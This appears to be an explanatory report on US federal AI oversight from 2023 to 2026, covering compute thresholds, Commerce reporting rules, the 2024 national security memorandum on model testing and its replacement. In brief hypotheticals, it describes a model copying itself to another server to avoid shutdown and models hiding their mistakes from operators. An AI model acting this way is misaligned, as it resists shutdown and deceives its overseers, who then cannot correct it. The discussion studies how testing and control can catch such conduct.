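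According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), xAI's Grok-3 was the first model estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. But the reporting duty also covered planned training, so a company preparing a run of that size in 2024 would have had to report it.

A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second could, at full capacity, perform the 10^26 operations needed to train a reportable model in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical capacity, and at 40 percent the training would take about a month. Nvidia's H100, a leading training chip in 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so about 100,000 of them would reach the threshold. The chip is twice as fast in less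 precise 8-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 would be enough. The order did not say which arithmetic to use, so an owner of 70,000 chips could not tell from its text whether to report them.

### The lower line for biology

The threshold for biology models was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. These models are trained on DNA, RNA or protein sequences written as strings of letters, and can propose new ones. The same threshold would have been very low for ordinary chatbots. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 127 models known to exceed it by 2024, most of them language models. Far fewer biology models were that large.

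ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, was one of them. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, which is about ten times the biology threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

ESM3 less clearly meets the definition of a dual-use foundation model. It has enough parameters, but the company could reasonably argue that protein data is not "broad data" and that designing proteins does not span a wide range of contexts. The interim threshold covered ESM3 whether or not it met the definition.

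Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* points out that the word "primarily" created a gap, because a model can train on a great deal of biological data without that data being most of its training data. For example, a general model could take 5 × 10^25 operations to train, with a fifth of them spent on gene and protein sequences. That fifth is 100 times the biology threshold, but the developer would not have to report it, because the model is not primarily biological and its total is under 10^26.

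### When size and danger come apart

A company can calculate a model's compute from its plans months before anyone could test the model, and officials can check the figure against the chips the company owns. The threshold also spared small companies from reporting. These are good reasons to use compute to decide which companies to question, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. If its developer then fine-tuned it until it could break into many kinds of computer system without help, the model would meet every part of the definition, but the developer would have no duty to report it. Conversely, a company that spent 2 × 10^26 operations on a weather model would be over the interim threshold, which applied to "any model," although the company could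 argue that a weather model is not even potentially dual-use.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that wants strong oversight of AI, listed reasons why training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capability. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, less than GPT-4 used. Fine-tuning a model or giving it tools can improve a particular ability with little extra compute. Some models also become more capable when they use more compute to answer, as OpenAI's o1 did in 2024. MIRI still called training compute the best measure available and asked Commerce to revise the threshold regularly.

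Later events have strengthened the criticism, because models kept improving quickly while the largest known training runs hardly grew. The largest by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, only slightly more than Grok-3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts reports that ever larger initial training runs no longer improved models enough for companies, and describes the disappointed reaction to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

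A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Commerce had the power to raise or lower the threshold, but neither change would have solved the problem of small, dangerous models. The order lacked the second trigger needed to cover them, such as a duty to report any model in which the company's own tests had found a dangerous ability.

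### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, for foreign developers who rent American computers. It lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. Biden relied on an emergency declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. He notified Congress on the day he signed the order, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023).

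The order directed Commerce to propose rules for companies that rent out computing power over the internet. When a foreign person used such a company's service to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, the company would have to report the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. It would also have to bar foreign resellers from offering its service unless they passed on the same information. A further rule would require resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities, using details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

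The interim test for cloud companies' reports on foreign customers was narrower than the test for American developers. A foreign customer's run counted only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and used a cluster above the cluster threshold. With 20,000 H100s, a fifth of the number needed to reach that threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, a customer could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about five months. An American developer would have had to report such a run, but a cloud company would not have had to report it for a foreign customer.

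Cloud companies' duty to report also depended on what they could observe. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the customer's compute, but it may not know whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. MIRI wanted cluster owners to report how their computing was divided between training and running models, and acknowledged that owners would have to learn what their customers were doing.

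The order covered foreign persons in general, so a French start-up renting American chips would come under this duty just as a Chinese one would. But a Chinese laboratory training a model on its own chips in China would come under neither duty. Commerce had proposed a draft of the cloud rule by January 29, 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

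### From one survey to quarterly reports

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau did not publicly name the companies.

By October 2024, companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their large computing clusters and their plans to train powerful models, according to the White House (2024). Little else about their reports is public, because the DPA makes them confidential. No publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by then, so the red-team results presumably came from smaller models or from ones still in development.

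In September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace the single survey with a standing duty to report. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required a company to email the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify one. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

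The questions would cover the order's three subjects, plus other information about safety, reliability or national security concerns. The list was open-ended, so the bureau could ask about other topics.

The reporting duty would apply to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A university could count as a "company." The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies," and acknowledged that the thresholds were above "all or virtually all models in use."

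The bureau changed some of the order's interim tests. A cluster no longer had to be in a single data center, so an owner could not avoid reporting by splitting it across two sites. But the links between machines had to be faster than 300 gigabits per second instead of 100, which would exclude some clusters. Biology models would get a separate survey.

The proposal also counted only the operations in a training run, whereas the order had counted all those used to train a model. If a company took Llama 3.1-405B and trained it further with 7 × 10^25 operations, the model's total would be 1.08 × 10^26, above the order's threshold of 10^26, though neither run would exceed 10^26 by itself. The proposal defined "training run" so loosely that the company could not be sure whether to add the two together.

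### What the commenters wanted

Companies and their trade groups mostly complained about the workload. The bureau had estimated 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each for 15 companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called this too low because a report would need engineers, testers, sales forecasters and lawyers. It asked for annual reports. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, would accept reports once or twice a year. It also wanted 60 days to answer questions, an explicit exemption from public records requests, a consistent way to measure compute, and a safer way than email to send confidential information.

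The request for better security was sensible. The complaint about hours was less persuasive, since 333 hours is about eight weeks of one person's work. Even if the bureau's estimate was ten times too low, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees.

Less frequent reports would also have worsened a timing problem that existed even with quarterly ones. If a company decided on April 20 to begin a large run on May 1, it would have just missed the April 15 notice. The bureau would first hear of the run on July 15 and might not get answers until mid-August, by which time the company could have finished and released the model. MIRI proposed that companies report unexpected runs promptly, for example within one business week.

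METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) identified a more serious drafting problem. The rule's binding text had dropped the order's list of red-team subjects, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication, and the list remained only in the preamble. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, asked the bureau to put it back. It also objected to a phrase, carried over from the order, about measures to "improve performance" on red-team tests, because a higher score on a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon means the model is more dangerous.

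METR also suggested measurements that the bureau could request. It named a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges and proposed comparing how well people planned biological weapons tasks with and without a model's help. For evasion of human control, the definition's third example, it suggested only that companies report how reliably their methods detected deceptive models. Those reports would not directly show whether a company's model had deceived anyone.

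Some groups did not want the government to depend only on what companies chose to tell it. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary channel for employees and outsiders. The Future of Life Institute proposed a confidential channel for workers, as well as a registry of large collections of advanced chips. These proposals addressed a weakness in company reporting, since an employee might know about a worrying result that the company had described vaguely or left out.

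The leading developers did not oppose mandatory reporting in principle. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, says that Anthropic asked for twice-yearly reporting, more time and some changes to the definitions. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected to any use of the DPA outside an emergency. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. Explicit authorization would have settled most of the dispute over section 705.

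Bullock expected the bureau to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. Commerce had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order. No final rule followed, so the first quarterly notices never came due.

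## Frontier AI in the 2024 National Security Memorandum

The month after Commerce proposed quarterly reporting by AI companies, President Biden issued the National Security Memorandum (NSM) on AI. His 2023 order had required companies to give the government information about their models. In the NSM, he told agencies to learn to test the models themselves, though they could test a model only if the company agreed to provide it.

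### What the memorandum was for

Biden called for the memorandum in section 4.8 of the 2023 order. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) set three objectives. The United States should lead the world in developing safe AI, its security agencies should use powerful models with appropriate safeguards, and it should help build international rules. All three involve managing risk, but most of the tasks for testing models are in section 3.3, under the first.

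Much of the memorandum covers subjects other than testing. Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security Departments to use every legal power they had to bring AI experts into the country. Intelligence officials had to list the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors were most likely to disrupt, and defense officials had to make it easier for companies without experienced contracting teams to sell to them. CSIS noted that the memorandum never mentions China, but Hanna Dohmen, an analyst quoted in CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, thought worry about rivals like China was part of the motive.

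Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the public case for the memorandum on the day of its release. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan (2024) said that AI differed from earlier technological leaps, such as electrification, nuclear weapons and the internet, because it was developing faster, nobody knew how far it would go, and private companies were leading the work. Some experts he had met expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially within the decade, while others thought progress had stalled or soon would. He wanted a policy that would work in either case. Testing new models as they appear fits that aim fairly well, since officials can do it without first deciding which experts are right.

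He also argued that safety rules would speed up the government's use of AI, just as safety standards had once let trains run faster. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), an official made the narrower argument that agencies tend to experiment less when they don't know what the law allows. CSIS added that civil servants worry about breaking rules they have never heard of. This is a good argument for clear rules, but many of the memorandum's instructions apply only "as appropriate," which leaves nervous officials about as unsure of what is allowed as they were before.

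### A second definition

President Biden's 2024 National Security Memorandum defines a frontier AI model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance," judged on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities. It also keeps the definitions from his 2023 executive order, so it uses both "frontier AI model" and "dual-use foundation model."

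| | Dual-use foundation model (2023) | Frontier AI model (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | Tens of billions of parameters | None |
| What the model must do | Perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk, or be easy to modify so that it does | Perform near the best level across general tasks |
| Whether a model can drop out | Not merely because others improve | Yes, once enough others surpass it |

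The two classes overlap heavily because the best general models are usually large and good at some dangerous tasks. But a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for hacking and mediocre at everything else could be a dual-use foundation model without being a frontier model. An 8-billion-parameter model that matched the leading models on public benchmarks would be a frontier model but too small to meet the 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model.

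A model that falls behind the frontier also keeps any dangerous capabilities it had. GPT-4, for example, was at the frontier in 2023 and is far behind it now, but it can still do everything it could do then. Selecting models by whether they are at the frontier is reasonable for testing before release, because officials know least about the newest models, but it is a poor way to decide which models already in use deserve attention.

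The definition is also vague. The memorandum does not specify how near a model must be to the cutting edge, and developers can raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions. This did little harm because no company's legal duties depended on the term, and officials only had to work out which developers to contact. Such vagueness would be a serious defect in a law with criminal penalties.

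### What AISI had to do

The memorandum assigned most of the work to the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the Commerce Department. No statute had created AISI, and an official on the press call described the memorandum as its "formal charter." AISI would be the developers' main point of contact and would arrange voluntary tests of their models before and after release. Other agencies that tested models, or paid for tests, had to send AISI the results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

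AISI's permanent task was to lead unclassified safety testing of frontier models before release. Biden listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" among the risks to assess. The tests should also, as appropriate, address risks to civil rights and liberties, including privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. So a security directive allowed AISI to examine whether a model treats job applicants unfairly, which the Defense Production Act (DPA) gave officials no good basis to ask. But Biden set no deadline for the testing on civil rights and liberties.

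He did set one for a first round of tests. Within 180 days, by April 22, 2025, AISI had to "pursue" preliminary testing of at least two frontier models before their release. It would assess whether the models could

- help with offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these capabilities.

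AISI could add other risks that it identified.

The item on autonomous behavior clearly covers a model that can run a fraud or break into a network without a person guiding each step. Whether it covers loss of control is less clear. A model that copies itself to another server to avoid being switched off might count as malicious, but a model that hides its mistakes from its operators because training rewarded it for looking successful might not. "System autonomy," in AISI's permanent task, is broad enough to cover both. Biden's definition of AI safety also includes harm from the "unintended behavior" of models, so AISI had grounds to study such cases.

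The last item on the list covers an indirect danger. A general model might lack the biological knowledge to design a pathogen but have enough engineering skill to train a specialized model that could. A tester who only asked the general model about pathogens would miss this.

The memorandum required AISI to report the risks it found, and any suitable remedies, to the developer, the national security adviser and other agencies before the model's release. If AISI or another agency concluded that a dual-use foundation model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer. The memorandum did not give AISI, the adviser or the other agencies any power to delay the release.

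By the same April date, AISI had to publish guidance for developers on testing and managing risks. NIST had already released a draft on misuse in July 2024. AISI's guidance was to explain how to measure a model's usefulness for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, and how to check that safeguards work. It would also cover what Biden called societal risks, such as people using models to harass or impersonate others. Separately, AISI had to develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

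Finally, AISI had to submit a report to the president within 270 days and every year after that. Besides its findings, AISI had to include an assessment of whether the available test methods were adequate. This was a sensible requirement because a dangerous model can pass a weak test.

### Orders to agencies, requests to companies

Biden's memorandum made each of AISI's testing tasks "voluntary" and the two-model test "subject to private sector cooperation." He could direct Commerce, Energy and the National Security Agency (NSA), but he would have needed a statute to make a developer hand over a model, and he did not invoke one for this program.

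In November 2024, a developer with a large enough model had to report its own red-team results under the DPA, but it could refuse to let AISI run any tests. The government might have tried to close that gap with its power under section 705 to inspect a company's records and premises. But running a company's unreleased model for weeks is much more intrusive than reading its files, and the attempt would have invited a lawsuit, which the reporting duty never faced.

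On the press call, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' safety promises binding. The official said the administration was still working with Congress on proposals, and that the memorandum was mainly about "making commitments ourselves as a government."

In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the Future of Life Institute welcomed AISI's larger role but called for binding requirements. The institute had a good point about incentives, since the developer with the most worrying model has the most reason to keep testers away. But Biden could not have imposed such requirements by memorandum. AISI also did not need every company's cooperation to meet its first target. It had already signed testing agreements with two developers in August 2024, as the law firm Covington pointed out.

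Agencies do not need consent for open-weight models, because they can download them like anyone else. They can do so only once the models are public, however, when a warning would come too late to prevent the release.

The institute also cautioned against a "purely competitive approach" and urged work with strategic competitors. Biden had taken some steps toward this. He gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for international AI rules that included guidance on engaging competitors, and Sullivan noted that American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva that May to discuss AI risk. The criticism is fairer as a comment on emphasis, since the memorandum has far more detail on staying ahead of competitors than on working with them.

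### What classified testing adds and hides

Biden divided the testing by subject and by secrecy. The dates below count from October 24, 2024.

| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AISI, first tests by April 22, 2025 | NSA, able to test by February 21, 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy | Energy, to seek the ability by February 21, 2025 and finish first evaluations by April 22 |
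| Biological and chemical weapons | AISI, first tests by April 22, 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI to write a plan by May 22, 2025; Energy to start a pilot project by July 21 |
| Autonomous malicious behavior, and building other dangerous models | AISI, first tests by April 22, 2025 | None assigned |
| Civil rights and liberties | AISI, as appropriate, with no deadline | None assigned |

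Secrecy can help in testing AI models, most clearly on nuclear weapons. A tester without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's confident answer about bomb design is right. Department of Energy staff can check it against "restricted data," the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons. Similarly, the NSA can compare a model's hacking with methods it does not discuss publicly. Keeping test questions secret also makes it harder for developers to train on them and avoids giving hints to would-be attackers.

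The Department of Energy does this testing mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration. The department had to build automated tests, let human experts probe the models, and set up a secure way to receive models that companies wanted to protect. It also had to test models both as the developer supplied them and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which can show what a thief might get out of a model once its safeguards are removed. The department had 30 days to complete an initial evaluation after receiving the model at the right level of classification, so a company that wanted to release a model quickly had to submit it early.

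The Department of Energy's yearly report to the president had to recommend any corrective action, including steps to protect restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Restricted data posed a legal complication because a commercial model might derive secret weapons information by itself, and the government has long argued that such information is secret no matter who produces it.

The biological and chemical work was further behind, and Biden first asked for a plan. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists, among the memorandum's more unusual requirements, safeguards so that nobody would mistake the evaluations for "offensive capability development." A government laboratory that secretly tests whether a model can make a virus spread more easily might look to other countries as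 if it were developing a weapon.

Almost nobody can check classified tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the questions were hard enough or whether officials ignored a bad result. Even the developer may receive a warning without the evidence for it, which makes the problem harder to fix and the finding harder to dispute. AISI's unclassified tests could have made up for some of this secrecy, but Biden told AISI to report to him and did not require it to publish its results.

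The lack of a classified program for autonomy is easier to defend. State secrets are of little use in judging whether a model deceives its operators, and open work lets more outside scientists help. But the lack of a program did mean that autonomy risk had fewer agencies, laboratories and deadlines assigned to it than weapons risks did.

### The TRAINS taskforce

AISI had few weapons experts, so it needed to work with agencies that had them. On November 20, 2024, less than a month after the memorandum, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chaired. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the other founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes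 of Health.

The members agreed to develop new tests together, run joint red-team exercises and assess national security risks. If a model suggested a way to disable a water system's controls, for example, AISI could contribute its knowledge of the model, the cybersecurity agency could say whether the attack would work on real equipment, and the NSA could judge whether it would help a capable attacker.

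NIST listed the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more." Critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities go beyond the four capabilities in AISI's first round of tests. The list omits autonomy and civil rights, although Biden had included both in AISI's permanent task. The taskforce's membership probably explains much of this, since it included no civil rights agency, but the words "and more" left room for other subjects.

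### Rules for the government's own AI

Biden made agencies, rather than AISI, responsible for judging the AI they wanted to use for national security. They had to do so under the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which came out on the same day as the memorandum. The framework covers AI that forms part of a national security system, such as a network that carries classified information or directs military forces. It applies to older and narrower AI as well as to frontier models.

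Agencies may not use AI to track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They may not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also may not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

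Several of these bans are narrower than they look. An agency could track a woman because she joined a march and had an old arrest record, then say it was not acting "solely" on her protest. The ban on "unlawfully" suppressing speech covers only what is already illegal. The nuclear rule is stricter, though it still allows AI to sort satellite images for the president's advisers as long as a person stays in the loop.

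Other uses are "high-impact," and an agency may proceed with them if it takes precautions. One example is using AI to mark travelers as suspected terrorists. Before using such a system, the agency must write down the system's purpose and risks, show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives, and test the system in realistic conditions. It must also check for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups where that is relevant, train operators not to defer to the system, and make clear who is accountable for the decisions. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use the system.

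An agency that uses AI in ways that affect federal staff, including in hiring, must also consult its workforce, tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and let them appeal to a human where practicable. These national security rules would therefore give some protection to a woman rejected for a job at an intelligence agency because of a biased model, but none to applicants at a restaurant chain that used the same model.

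An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a precaution for up to a year, and may renew the waiver, if the precaution would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, do exceptionally grave damage to national security, or increase the risk to privacy, civil liberties or safety. The officer must report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024). Departments must publish the number of waivers every year but need not disclose what they were for.

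In a July 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), civil liberties groups urged Biden to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and to leave no loopholes for national security systems. The policy did ban some uses, and agencies cannot waive those bans, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. But the American Civil Liberties Union said that the policy mostly let agencies "decide for themselves" how to reduce risks, and Patrick Toomey, one of its lawyers, objected that it lacked independent oversight. In *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*, Miller (2024) reported a similar complaint from the Center for Democracy and Technology.

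The waiver rules support the critics' view. The officer who grants a waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system, and must consult the agency's civil liberties officer but doesn't have to follow the advice. Independent review of a high-impact system is required only "to the extent practicable," and the reviewer can be another official of the same agency. A contributor to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, preferred the framework to the memorandum but thought it was too early to tell whether the memorandum's exceptions were real edge cases.

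Still, the framework gave officials specific instructions, and its value became clearer after Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new directive had no comparable list of forbidden uses or required precautions.

### Deadlines before and after the change of president

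Biden signed the memorandum 88 days before he left office, and few of its deadlines fell within that time. Defense and intelligence officials had until November 23, 2024, to form a working group on buying AI, and the chief AI officers of the main security agencies had until December 8 to form a coordination group. The framework required every agency it covered to have a chief AI officer by December 23. The 90-day tasks, including a review of intelligence priorities, were due on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration. The testing tasks in section 3.3 that had deadlines were all due after that.

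AISI and its British counterpart tested two models before release and published the results ahead of AISI's April deadline. The results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November 2024, and those for OpenAI's o1 in December. But Anthropic had released the Claude model two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so AISI met the two-model target under Biden only if a test finished before the signing counts. AISI also published a second draft of its misuse guidance in January 2025, which was progress toward the April deadline for guidance but did not satisfy it.

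Other agencies also moved quickly. Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* notes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued guidance in late November on acquiring and using foundation models.

It is much harder to tell how many deadlines agencies met after January 20, 2025. Biden had asked them to report their progress to the president through the national security adviser, so there is little public record of missed deadlines. The last dated task in section 3.3, guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer, was due on April 17, 2026, seven weeks before Trump rescinded the memorandum.

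In Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), a former Pentagon official said that carrying out the memorandum would be critical whoever won the November election. An analyst said in the same article that the two parties agreed about threats such as AI helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The TRAINS taskforce is some evidence of this agreement, because it kept working after AISI became CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

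## Revocation: what ended in 2025 and what carried on

When Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, he inherited Biden's executive order on AI, a proposed reporting rule, a national security memorandum and a testing institute inside the Commerce Department. He revoked the order that day. The memorandum stayed in force for another 501 days, and the institute still exists under its third name. Trump's preferences explain part of this difference, and the legal form of each measure explains much of the rest.

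### Four ways to end a policy

A president revokes an executive order by signing another. The instructions in the old order lapse, but the guidance, contracts and rules that agencies produced under it generally remain in effect until the agencies change them.

A proposed rule binds nobody, so companies are in the same position whether the agency publishes a notice withdrawing it or never finishes it. Once a rule is final, the agency usually has to write a new rule to remove it.

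Shaw (2025) points out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that a president can rescind all or part of a predecessor's national security memorandum without Congress's permission, by issuing a new memorandum or an executive order. The president can also informally tell agency heads to stop carrying it out. The text then remains in force, and outsiders may see no sign of the change.

Only Congress can repeal a statute. It can also let a temporary one expire, as it did with the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lapsed briefly in the autumn of 2025.

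### The order went, but the powers behind it stayed

Trump's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the 2023 AI order and 77 other Biden-era orders and memoranda. In the opening paragraph, Trump attacked diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI. The revocation removed the instruction to the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers, which was the reason for the department's proposed quarterly reporting rule.

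Revoking the 2023 order did not erase everything that agencies had done under it, so three days later Trump ordered a review. *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed three of his advisers to check those actions against a new policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the policy, as far as the law allowed. Where that would take time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise, rather than cancel, two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

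Neither order changed the DPA, and Trump kept using it. In *Executive Order 14236* (2025), issued on March 14, he canceled several of Biden's decisions under the Act, including those on infant formula, solar panels and heat pumps. Four months later, the Defense Department used the Act to buy shares in a mining company.

Section 705, the basis of the reporting duty, also survived. So did the 2012 order that allows the secretary of commerce to use it, because Trump left that order off both of his revocation lists. Commerce could therefore have sent AI developers another survey in February 2025 without a new instruction from the president, though the survey would have faced the same legal objections as before.

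The emergency powers Biden had used to seek reports on foreign customers of American cloud companies also outlasted his AI order. In a March 2025 letter to Congress, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump said that he had revoked the AI order but that the 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity "remains in effect." A president who wanted those reports again would not have to declare a new emergency.

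### How long the 2024 memorandum lasted

None of Trump's three orders from early 2025 rescinded or revised Biden's 25th National Security Memorandum (NSM), which covers AI. In the first order, Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's memoranda and recommend within 45 days, by March 6, which ones to rescind. On March 14, Trump revoked two of them, one on the national security workforce and one on arms sales.

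The review that Trump ordered on January 23 is harder to interpret. Biden issued the memorandum because his 2023 order called for one, as CSIS notes, so the memorandum arguably counts as an action taken under that order. But Trump told agency heads to suspend or rescind only agency actions, and an agency head cannot rescind a president's memorandum. At most, officials could have dropped guidance they had written to carry it out.

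The clearest evidence that Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 remained in force under Trump is that Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance." Trump would have had little reason to rescind a memorandum that had already ended. Biden's text was therefore formally in force for nearly six times as long under Trump as under Biden.

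The memorandum was still in force in June 2025, but agencies may not have followed it. Trump's officials could have told them informally to ignore parts of it, and the Commerce Department rewrote the testing institute's mission that month.

Shaw had expected Trump to cut the memorandum's references to bias and discrimination first, because that would leave the rest intact. He thought the testing provisions might survive, since they placed no obligations on companies. He also warned that Trump might find it easier to repeal the whole document and write replacements for the parts he liked, which is roughly what Trump did after waiting more than 16 months.

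### What replaced the memorandum

The White House's stated reasons in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) were that Biden's version had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the text of Biden's version, which told defense officials to make it easier for inexperienced contractors to sell to them.

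Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials. They do not include the secretary of commerce, who had received Biden's memorandum, and the public text does not mention Commerce or its testing institute. Trump was mostly concerned with AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use, whereas Biden had asked what new models might do to the public.

| | Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Trump's memorandum, 2026 |
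|---|---|---|
| Testing | The AI Safety Institute tests companies' models before release, with their consent; other agencies run classified tests | Defense and intelligence officials write standard methods for testing AI used in national security |
| Security | Intelligence officials identify weak points in the AI supply chain | Agencies help willing companies protect models and data centers |
| Control | The institute examines "system autonomy" and autonomous malicious behavior | Agencies must adopt only steerable and controllable systems, and suppliers must not be able to shut them off |

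The new testing methods were due by October 3, 2026, with publication only "where appropriate." Trump also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. These measures could make military AI more reliable, but they don't give officials the general task of examining models that the government does not intend to use. If a start-up were about to release a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and no security agency wanted to buy it, Biden's memorandum would have given the institute a clear reason to request a test, but NSPM-11 would not. Trump's June 2 order covers review before release, but it selects models by their hacking ability.

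NSPM-11 is stronger on protecting models from theft. Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and running joint exercises against simulated attackers. One danger it lists is malicious distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers, copying much of its ability without stealing its weights.

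One of the two concerns in the provisions on control is whether a system does what its users intend. Trump defined "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor it and take corrective action. He told agencies to prioritize research on both. The definitions are close to what researchers mean by alignment, though he tied the research to "mission requirements."

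The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The grammar leaves unclear whether a company could also disable a system with that approval, though the White House's summary suggests that it could.

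A developer might discover that a model on a military network hides its mistakes from its operators, and want to withdraw it at once. A commander would have good reason to object if the model were in use during an operation, and a private company should not be able to decide the outcome of a battle by cutting off a service. But the developer may understand the fault far better than anyone in the military. If the developer has given up the ability to intervene, the armed forces need their own people who can detect and correct the fault, and Trump's requirement of controllability assumes that they will have them.

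Trump also required agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for example for testing or an urgent mission, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

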